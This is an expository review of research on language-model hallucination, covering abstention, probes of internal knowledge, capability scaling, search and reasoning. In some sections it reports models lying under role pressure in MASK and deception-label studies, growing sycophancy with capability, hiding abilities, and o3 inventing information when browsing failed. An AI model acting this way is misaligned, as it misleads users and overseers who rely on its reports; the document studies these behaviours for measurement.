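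GPT-4o does abstain more often when it is less confident. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. These scores give a q of 37%, and an r between 39% and 51% if between a quarter and a half of guesses are right. The prompt encouraged caution by warning, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option.

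The researchers then compared each abstention with GPT-4o's confidence in its forced answer. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, and each 10-point rise in confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. GPT-4o therefore had real doubts about many of the answers that count as "withheld knowledge". Its preferred option also changed on 18% of questions once it was allowed to abstain, so a forced run doesn't always show which answer a model held back.

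### Asking the same question many times

A model that knows an answer should be able to give it repeatedly. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in CASAL, a method that trains a model to decline questions it can't answer. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled the question known if at least seven were right, and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They dropped the rest.

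With these labels, one can measure r directly. Before CASAL training, the tested model declined to answer 18% of the known questions in PopQA and about 8% of those in TriviaQA, both of which are trivia sets.

The strict threshold suits training, where a few clear examples are better than many doubtful ones, but it is less suitable for estimating how much a model knows. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, ten samples will produce the label "known" 17% of the time, "unknown" 17% of the time and no label 66% of the time. Dropping the middle cases removes the questions on which it is hard to tell knowledge from guessing. Sampling also can't detect an answer that the model has stored but fails to produce when asked in that way.

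In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had got wrong and asked them again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but no added hints. With ten rephrasings, the models gave the right answer at least once for 62% of the errors. For another 36%, they were wrong every time and never expressed doubt. This group shrank to 4% when the researchers added an instruction that invited "I don't know", because the models then admitted uncertainty at least once on most of the questions they never got right.

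Kim and colleagues point out that the share of answers never recovered is only an upper bound on the share a model can't access, since an eleventh rephrasing might succeed. But their test can also overstate knowledge, because it counts an answer as recovered after a single success. If a model's guesses are right 5% of the time, ten independent guesses will include at least one right answer 40% of the time. Across a pool of 30 rephrasings, the median rate of correct answers was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so the models could not produce many of the recovered answers reliably. Yang and colleagues would have labelled most such questions unknown.

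The estimate of k for a single model can depend heavily on what counts as knowing. Calderon and colleagues tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four separate questions about it, two of which reversed the direction, for example by giving the club and asking for the band. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third.

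The recall figure is the better guide to how many false statements a model will make, since users don't supply the Wikipedia passage. The storage figure is more useful for deciding how to prevent them, because more training text won't help much with a fact the model has already stored.

### Comparing neutral and pressured answers

The four-quantity model assumes that an AI model never lies, meaning that it never states a falsehood when it knows the truth. To find lies, researchers compare an AI model's answers with and without pressure to deceive, as Ren and colleagues do in MASK.

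The resulting labels can be uncertain, as Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) show in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, including ones where the model played a company representative, a user expressed a wrong opinion, or the model had a reason to hide an ability. After finding contradictions between neutral and pressured answers, the researchers gave GPT-5 the cases and the correct answers and asked it to separate deception from confusion. About 25% of the labels changed.

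Most of the changes came from settings that tested whether models agree with a user or with their own earlier statements. In the tests involving earlier statements, 46% of labels were unstable. The original labels counted every switch towards the suggested answer as a lie, but an unsure model may switch by chance. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, with or without pressure. It will be right when asked neutrally and wrong under pressure in 21% of cases, and each case would look like a lie. Researchers could measure this background rate by asking the neutral question twice.

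Even the revised labels are uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on between 60% and 100% of examples, depending on the category, and the annotator checked only about ten examples per category. Hopkins and colleagues find even their best labels difficult to trust. A difference of a few points between two models' measured rates of lying could easily come from labelling errors.

A neutral question may also fail to reveal what a model believes while it is under pressure. In one scenario, the model plays a media relations specialist at a drug company. Its manager wants to blame a recall on faulty packaging and play down possible contamination, and the model blames the packaging. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may hold different beliefs while it is playing such a role. If so, its answers to the neutral question and under pressure differ because the context changed, and it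 is wrong to call the second answer a lie.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether a proposed answer is correct. They tested three small open models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured how often the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones, and compared this with rankings based on the model's output probabilities.

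The probe detected more knowledge than any of the output-based rankings, by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling would classify all of these as unknown. However, the probe only had to recognise the right answer in a list, which is easier than recalling it. It had also been trained on about 2,000 questions of the same kinds, so it may have learned some general signs of a plausible answer.

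Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's internal confidence affects its decision to answer. They identified the pattern of activity that distinguished high confidence from low in Gemma 3 27B, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it. Between those settings, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The extra answers must therefore have been right about half the time, well above the quarter expected from guessing among four options. Raising the model's confidence had much the same effect as forcing it to answer, and the experiment confirmed that an internal confidence signal helps cause abstention.

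In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked why models answer when they shouldn't. They studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a score to every possible first word. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a word that would begin an abstention from the highest score for any other word. The sign of this margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

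The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them from answerable ones. It still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's components and trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates towards open, and separately towards closed, to see which resisted. The gates on a median of 5.2% of components did. Among these, the components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

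A small classifier that used only these components correctly decided whether to answer 81% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the model's own margin. It also cut the share of answerable questions wrongly declined from 32% to 13%. The models therefore contained useful information about when to abstain that they did not fully use, which suggests that q could fall without new knowledge.

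The explanation of how the components work is less certain. Removing the components that supposedly favour answering made models switch from abstaining to answering (31.7%) more often than from answering to abstaining (3.4%), so their role must be more complicated than their name implies.

The circuit also can't show whether a model knew an answer it got wrong. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that are unanswerable because nobody has a definite answer or because the supplied text lacks a necessary fact. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?"

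## Do more capable models make fewer false statements?

To find out whether capability itself reduces false statements, researchers usually compare many models, ranked by size, by training compute (the amount of arithmetic used to train them) or by scores on tests of general ability. More capable models generally give more correct answers, but they do not reliably give fewer false answers, and in one early comparison they gave more false answers.

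### Larger models were once less truthful

TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2021) tested models of several sizes from four families and found that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model in the study gave false but informative answers to 42% of the questions, compared with 6% for a human participant.

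The smaller models gave less informative answers, and TruthfulQA counts evasive replies as truthful, so evasion could explain some of their advantage. But Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, in which a model can't be vague, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J still did 12% worse than the 125-million-parameter one. No model did significantly better than random guessing on this version, so the small models weren't well informed either.

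*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies this result as unwanted imitation, which matches Lin and colleagues' account of imitative falsehoods. This explanation applies to questions that many people get wrong, so it gives no reason to expect larger models to make more mistakes about birthdays or kings.

The trend later reversed. The MASK paper by Ren and colleagues reports that among models larger than those of 2021, the bigger ones did better on TruthfulQA.

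### A single score for capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely TruthfulQA and other safety tests follow general capability. Their title is a name for presenting capability gains as progress in safety. The method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models (models that have had post-training) on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They rescaled each test so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
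2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is a model's capabilities score. It captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings agree exactly, about 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

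TruthfulQA had a correlation of 81.2% with the capabilities score and 83.1% with training compute. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with each other. TruthfulQA therefore ranked chat models much as another capability test would, and the researchers concluded that it seemed to measure accuracy under another name.

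They used a multiple-choice version with no option to abstain, so the result measures forced accuracy (F in the earlier formulas). It doesn't measure q, the share of its forced errors that a model still makes when it can decline to answer. More capable models had become better at telling facts from misconceptions, but they could still have been guessing just as often when they didn't know.

The correlation between calibration and accuracy depended on how calibration was measured. Among chat models, it was 95.5% for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. The correlation was 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

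The Brier score follows accuracy so closely because it is the sum of two parts. Let c be a model's confidence in an answer and p the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Then

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second part shrinks as p approaches 1, so greater accuracy lowers the score. Suppose one model is right on 50% of questions and always states 50% confidence, while another is right on 90% and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. The second model's lower score comes from its greater knowledge, so a developer would be wrong to report it as better calibration.

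More capable models were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. The correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy was −66.8% for chat models and −65.6% for base models. A more capable model might therefore make fewer false statements when asked neutrally, but more when the user has expressed a wrong opinion.

Scores on around half of the safety tests in *Safetywashing* were highly correlated with capability. The paper recommends that anyone who proposes a new safety test report this correlation, and that developers not present a gain on a highly correlated test as progress in safety.

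### Correlation is not the same as slope

The correlation between capability and test scores does not measure how much scores rise as models become more capable. Suppose that scores on one test rise from 50.0% for the weakest model to 50.5% for the strongest, and each more capable model scores higher than the last. The Spearman correlation is 100%, but the total gain is only half a point. On another test, scores might rise from 30% to 80%, with a few models out of order. The correlation is lower, but making a model more capable could raise its score far more.

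nostalgebraist raised this issue on the web forum LessWrong, in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post that summarises the *Safetywashing* paper. A diagram in the paper mentions both correlation and slope, but the methods section doesn't explain slope. nostalgebraist pointed out that once the correlation is known, the slope of a regression line only adds information about how widely the scores vary. It would be clearer to report that variation directly, or to report only the slope, which measures how much a score rises with capability.

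adamk, one of the paper's authors, largely agreed. The team had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for every test, and had not thought closely about whether slopes would be better. If scores barely vary between models of very different capability, adamk wrote, a targeted safety method will usually produce a larger gain than added capability does, even if the correlation is high. adamk added that this isn't always true, and that scores can also vary little for reasons unrelated to a test's quality.

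TruthfulQA remains a poor measure of honesty despite this objection, because its slope was also high, at 38.2 for chat models and 30.8 for base models. Scores therefore rose about a quarter more steeply with capability among models with post-training. The comparison is rough because the researchers calculated capabilities scores separately for the two groups. At face value, it suggests that capability gains and post-training reinforce each other, since the same gain in capability improves truthfulness more in models that have had post-training.

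### Do more capable models lie less?

To find out whether capability also affects lying, Ren and colleagues used MASK, their test that separates lies from other false statements. Each example centres on a claim, such as that the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The test has three steps.

1. **Elicit the belief.** The researchers ask the model the question three times with no pressure to deceive. If the answers agree and the question has a yes-or-no answer, they ask two related questions. If any of the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
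2. **Apply pressure.** They give the model a scenario in which honesty conflicts with another goal. It might have to write publicity for an employer, continue a draft that contains a falsehood or defend a false statement it has already made.
3. **Check for contradiction.** A second model reduces each reply to a position on the proposition, and a program compares the positions. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, it is a lie. Evasive replies and cases with no belief go into a separate category and do not count as lies.

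The belief also gives the model's accuracy, since the researchers can compare it with the truth.

The automatic labels agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about its earlier replies in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie, its admissions and denials matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Ren and colleagues compared 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families. Training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) but negatively with honesty (−59.9%), which they define as the share of examples on which a model does not lie. Models with more training compute tended to hold more true beliefs but also to contradict their beliefs more often.

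Some of the negative correlation may come from how MASK counts lies. Larger models answer the neutral questions more consistently, so they have more beliefs to contradict. Suppose two models each lie in half the cases where they have a belief. If the smaller one has a belief in 60% of cases and the larger one in 90%, they lie in 30% and 45% of all cases, so their honesty scores are 70% and 55%, although they are equally willing to lie. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the test's public leaderboard page, states that a model's honesty score rises when its beliefs are unclear.

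This effect can't explain most of the variation on the leaderboard. Scale Labs reports that about 25–35% of replies are evasive or lack a belief for every model, a range of 10 points, while honesty scores run from about 42% to 96%. In 27% of the leaderboard's examples, the prompt also gives the facts, so even a model that remembers little has them and can contradict them.

Capability also doesn't explain the gaps between leading models of the same period. The February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, scored 82%, while Google's experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025 scored 56%. Ren and colleagues conclude that high honesty scores probably come from design decisions and fine-tuning rather than from pretraining alone. They also tested two ways of making models more honest, and both helped somewhat.

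The correlation doesn't establish that scale makes models dishonest. The 27 models come from only five families, so they aren't 27 independent data points. Larger models may also be better at following instructions, including instructions to play a role that calls for a false statement. A small model that ignores its role and answers plainly would count as honest.

### Accuracy follows size, but guessing does not

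Models can make false statements without lying. On the questions in AA-Omniscience, the main danger is an overconfident guess. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources, on topics from tax to Python libraries. One question is which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The researchers revised or removed ambiguous questions and checked how difficult the rest were for leading models. In the prompt, they tell models that admitting they don't know is better than being wrong.

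Among models with published parameter counts, larger ones were clearly more accurate, but they did not consistently have lower conditional hallucination rates (h), which measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, because Llama's h of 51% was among the lowest.

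Equally accurate models can make different numbers of false statements. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their conditional hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 was therefore wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%, by the identity E = (1 − a) × h.

Models with very different accuracy can also make similar numbers of false statements. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2025, answered 16% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. The much more capable Claude Fable 5.1 has about the same error rate on Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard.

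| | Correct | Wrong | h | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |

By the midpoint split, Fable's higher accuracy removes about 25 points of error compared with Haiku, but its higher h adds about 25, so their error rates match. Fable would be wrong on only 8% of all questions if it declined as large a share of the questions it couldn't get right as Haiku did. Even with matching error rates, people have much better reason to trust an answer from Fable, because far more of its answers are right.

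The match is approximate because the two models took different versions of the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis found that these changes lowered net scores by an average of 2 points, far too little to explain the 52-point gap in accuracy.

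The lack of a clear relationship with size doesn't mean that larger models make more false statements. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post that quotes Artificial Analysis, contrasts the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, with an h of 94%, with the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, with an h of 28%. The post says that training on large volumes of factual text teaches a model to always have an answer. The figures can't establish this, since different companies built the two models and they could differ in many ways besides size.

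### Two small models with matched scores

A better comparison would use two models that know about the same amount but differ in how often they abstain. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pair, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B.

The test prompts a model to write an overview of about 200 words on a random person, place or work from Wikidata, an open database of facts. The overview must include three specific details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. The test first compares the reply with the subject's Wikipedia description, by overall meaning and by shared words. A reply that is similar enough counts as aligned, and any other attempt counts as a hallucination. The test then checks the three details in each aligned reply.

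Llama and Gemma each produced aligned replies for 38.80% of subjects. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and abstained on 31.20%, while Gemma hallucinated on nearly twice as many, 58.67%, and abstained on 2.53%. In the second stage, each model got about 52% of the details wrong.

The same pattern appears among larger models. The shares below are calculated from the rates Robertson and colleagues publish for the first stage of the test.

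| Model | Parameters (billions) | Aligned | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 39% | 59% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 47% | 14% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 | 55% | 7% | 38% |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 76% | 24% | 1% |

Kimi K2 is 50 times the size of gpt-oss-20b and gave aligned replies for more than three times as many subjects, but it hallucinated slightly more often because it almost never abstained. Greater capability still made attempted replies more reliable. Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, an average of 55% of attempted replies failed the first stage, compared with 12% for the larger proprietary models.

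The matched pair shows that models with equal scores can have very different error rates, but it doesn't prove that Llama and Gemma had equal knowledge. Alignment measures similarity to a description, and the alignment stage agreed with human judges only 79% of the time. Llama may also have abstained on subjects it had knowledge of. If a third of its abstentions replaced replies that would have aligned, it could have produced aligned replies for about 49% of subjects, and some of its advantage would come from knowledge. Gemma abstained so rarely that its abstentions can't have lowered its score much.

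### What a correlation cannot rule out

More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training. Another commenter on the LessWrong post, shash42, objected that this could explain some of the correlations in *Safetywashing*. If so, TruthfulQA scores might have risen with capability because developers were training their best models to avoid falsehoods. The commenter also pointed out that researchers could artificially lower a correlation by selecting more models with safety training.

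adamk replied that nobody should read the correlations as causal, and that the method makes most sense for models trained with similar techniques, or even from one family. The team had expected post-training to change the correlations more than it did.

The paper's results for base models, which have had no post-training, partly test the objection. The correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability was still 69.7%, so honesty training is unlikely to explain most of the link.

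Another test is to compare models that differ mainly in size. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) does this for code with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which share a training recipe. The paper tests them with requests for programs that can't exist, because computer science theory rules them out or because they depend on a plausible-sounding software package that nobody has written. The right response is to point out the problem, so a model that writes the code anyway has hallucinated.

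The two gpt-oss models each hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but no better on plausible inventions (80% against 79%). Across the 17 models in the study, the average rate on theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. But even the largest models hallucinated on 85% of requests involving invented packages for the programming languages JavaScript and Rust.

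On KGHaluBench, by contrast, the larger gpt-oss model gave more aligned replies than the smaller one and hallucinated on fewer subjects (14% versus 22%). Size helped this pair most on questions that had an answer. A model can work out from theory that a program is impossible, but a new, plausible package name gives it little to reason from, so it must recognize that it has no memory of the package and say so.

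*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist and found no steady improvement with size. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were generally better at abstaining up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version hallucinated substantially more. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also did worse than smaller Llama models. Training could make a large difference between models of the same size. Google's Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 90% of invented biomedical terms, while MedGemma 4B, a version specialised for medicine, hallucinated on 47%. But specialised versions of another model, Mistral, did worse than the original, so additional training in a subject doesn't reliably make a model better at abstaining when it lacks knowledge.

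Even models in the same family may differ in more than size. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them to imitate a larger model's outputs. A small model could learn from a cautious larger model to say "I don't know" without acquiring most of its knowledge. The two would then have similar conditional hallucination rates. If the larger model needed its size to develop that caution, comparing them would wrongly suggest that size made no difference.

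Comparing large and small models overstates how much capability reduces false statements if the large models received more honesty training, and understates it if distillation passed large models' good habits on to the small ones. The flat relationship between size and h on AA-Omniscience could mean that capability has no effect on guessing, or that these or other influences happen to cancel out.

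## How much do search and step-by-step reasoning reduce errors?

Researchers can turn search or reasoning on and off in a single trained model and ask it the same questions, which gives cleaner evidence than comparing different models. With search on, the model can send queries to a search engine and add the results to the text it is working from. With reasoning on, the model writes intermediate text before it answers. Neither setting changes the model's parameters, so the model has the same stored facts and the same training in when to admit ignorance with or without them.

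Turning on search or step-by-step reasoning can still change how willing the model is to answer. A drop in errors may therefore come from the accuracy term or the behaviour term, even though nobody has trained the model to be more honest.

### The same model with and without search

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, or safety report, with results for its reasoning model o3 on two tests without browsing. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave results for o3 with browsing on the same tests. The last two columns use the midpoint split.

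| Test | Right / wrong without browsing | Right / wrong with browsing | Accuracy term (points) | Behaviour term (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 49% / 51% | 95.4% / 4.6% | −46.4 | 0 |
| PersonQA | 59% / 33% | 96.6% / 2.4% | −28.4 | −2.2 |

On SimpleQA, o3 answered nearly every question in both runs, so the entire drop in errors came from more correct answers. The size of the drop is less certain because OpenAI updates its models after release. OpenAI's August figures for o3 without browsing were 54% right and 46% wrong, which would make the drop 41 percentage points.

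Both tests suit search well because they ask for short, publicly available facts. Some of the errors that remain with browsing on may be faults in the test. ChatGPT agent, a related system that researches more thoroughly, answered only 91.4% of SimpleQA correctly. When OpenAI investigated, it found cases where the agent had uncovered possible flaws in the grading, such as reliance on Wikipedia pages that may be inaccurate.

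OpenAI also tested longer answers for the GPT-5 system card. Two sets of prompts came from LongFact, which asks about broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places. A third came from FActScore, which asks for biographies. o3 listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them with its browsing tool. OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show the share of claims that were false.

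| Model | Test | Browsing off | Browsing on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 24% |
| o3 | LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 35% |
| o3 | FActScore | 24.2% | 5.7% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking | LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 36% |
| gpt-5-thinking | LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 43% |
| gpt-5-thinking | FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |

Search helped most with biographies, probably because they depend on details that appear in few documents. It helped least with broad concepts, which many documents explain.

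On all three tests, gpt-5-thinking had a lower rate of false claims without browsing than o3 had with it, so search can't explain the gap between the two models. These rates also can't be split into accuracy and behaviour terms, because they count claims rather than questions. A model could lower its rate by leaving out doubtful details or by adding easy ones. A false web page could also mislead both the model that wrote the answer and the model that checked it.

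OpenAI's later *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, made errors in fewer than 1% of its claims in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations.

### Errors that remain with search

A model with a search engine still has to decide what to look for, find it and read it correctly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests from Google, measures some of these skills separately. It has separate tests of memory, search, answering from a supplied document and answering questions about images. In the search test, every model used the same search engine.

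The table shows results from memory and with search for five of the 15 models. Wrong answers are the share left after subtracting correct answers and abstentions, so they may include a few answers the grader couldn't classify.

| Model | Memory test, right / wrong | Search test, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% / 22.2% | 83.8% / 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% / 34.9% | 63.9% / 23.5% |
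| GPT-5 | 55.7% / 31.0% | 77.7% / 13.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% / 55.5% | 73.2% / 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% / 16.4% | 67.9% / 9.6% |

GPT-5 mini scored about a quarter as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory but slightly higher when using search. Evidently, a model that stores few facts can make up for it by looking them up well. However, the two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the effect of search. The search test may also be harder for Google's models, because Cheng and colleagues removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search and, from one group, questions that Gemini could answer with it.

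On another group of questions, the Gemini models available at the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it. These questions require two steps, such as identifying a drug from its database number and then finding the month in which a European regulator gave it a special designation. The 8-point gain is far smaller than o3's gain on SimpleQA, where a single search can often find the answer.

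Even a model that has the right document can misreport it. In the document test, models write long replies based only on a supplied text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, and o3 scored 36.2%. The test checks whether the document supports a reply, so some failures may be true statements that the model added from memory.

A search tool can also fail, and the model must then recognise that it has found nothing. When OpenAI disabled browsing tools or made them return errors, o3 gave deceptive replies in 61% of cases, for example by inventing the information it should have looked up. The rate for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained on such failures, was 11%.

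### Turning reasoning on

Reasoning adds no outside information, so on closed-book questions it can only help a model use what it has stored. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compared six models' answers with reasoning off, or at a minimal setting, to their answers after a few hundred tokens of reasoning. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The table gives the results on a sample of 800 SimpleQA questions, with the midpoint split added.

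| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Accuracy term (points) | Behaviour term (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | −6.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | −5.3 | −36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | +0.3 | −47.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | +0.3 | −15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | −4.7 | +23.7 |
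| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | −1.6 | +10.4 |

The behaviour term is larger for every model except GPT-5. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B abstained on 67% of questions instead of 19%, so its error rate fell by 47 points even though it got slightly fewer questions right. Its instructions were to answer only when sure, and reasoning may have let it consider whether it was. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained less with reasoning, on 30% of questions instead of 58%, and many of its additional answers were wrong.

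Reasoning helped some models recall facts. Without it, GPT-5 mini attempted 97% of the questions, so its accuracy of 15% is close to what it would have scored if forced to answer them all. With reasoning, it got 22% right despite declining 37% of the questions, so greater willingness to answer can't explain the gain. Greater willingness might explain part of GPT-5's larger gain, because GPT-5 had declined more than half of the questions at the minimal reasoning setting and may have known some of the answers.

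The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than the others because Zhao and colleagues also changed the prompt when reasoning was on, insisting that Claude use all of its reasoning tokens.

Reasoning raised accuracy more on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, but its error rate also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%. It had abstained on 75% of the questions at the minimal setting. By the midpoint split, higher accuracy lowered the error rate by 14 percentage points, and answering more often raised it by 19.

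### Thinking for longer

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept reasoning on and varied its length in 14 models. They used SimpleQA, FRAMES and the memory test from FACTS, all without search. The method depended on the model:

- GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b have low, medium and high effort settings, while Grok-3 mini has only low and high.
- For two Gemini 2.5 models and Claude Sonnet 4, they set a budget of between 256 and 4,096 reasoning tokens.
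- For five open models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, they inserted the word "Wait" up to 12 times when the model tried to stop reasoning.

Most models gained little or no accuracy from longer reasoning. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed. The Gemini models improved at first as their reasoning budgets grew, mainly because the smallest budgets cut them off before they had finished.

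On SimpleQA, error rates rose by about 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. They fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

To find out why, the researchers looked at questions that a model got wrong at one level of reasoning effort but not at the other. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini got wrong only at low effort, it abstained on 93.1% at high effort and answered only 6.9% correctly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the share of abstentions was 88.8%. By contrast, gpt-oss-20b had abstained at low effort on 95.0% of the questions that it got wrong only at high effort.

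More computation therefore changed the number of false statements mostly by changing which questions the models attempted. A developer who saw only Grok-3 mini's lower error rate might credit better recall, when the model had mostly become more cautious. The developer might also mistake gpt-oss-20b's extra errors for a loss of knowledge.

The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how it came to answer despite initial uncertainty. When asked about an award, it first wrote that the year was "maybe" 2005, then invented supporting details, and finally expressed fair confidence in a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs. They also found that the final wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence of confirmation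 bias than it seems, because the percentages depend on the length of the reasoning. An answer that first appears after 100 tokens is halfway through a 200-token text but only a tenth of the way through a 1,000-token one.

Some abstentions at low effort also resulted mostly from the token limit rather than from doubt. With 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied "I don't know" to a question about the amount of a defendant's bond, after the limit stopped it partway through planning how to recall the figure. With 512 tokens, it finished and gave a wrong amount. The error rate was lower at the smaller budget partly because the limit cut the reasoning short.

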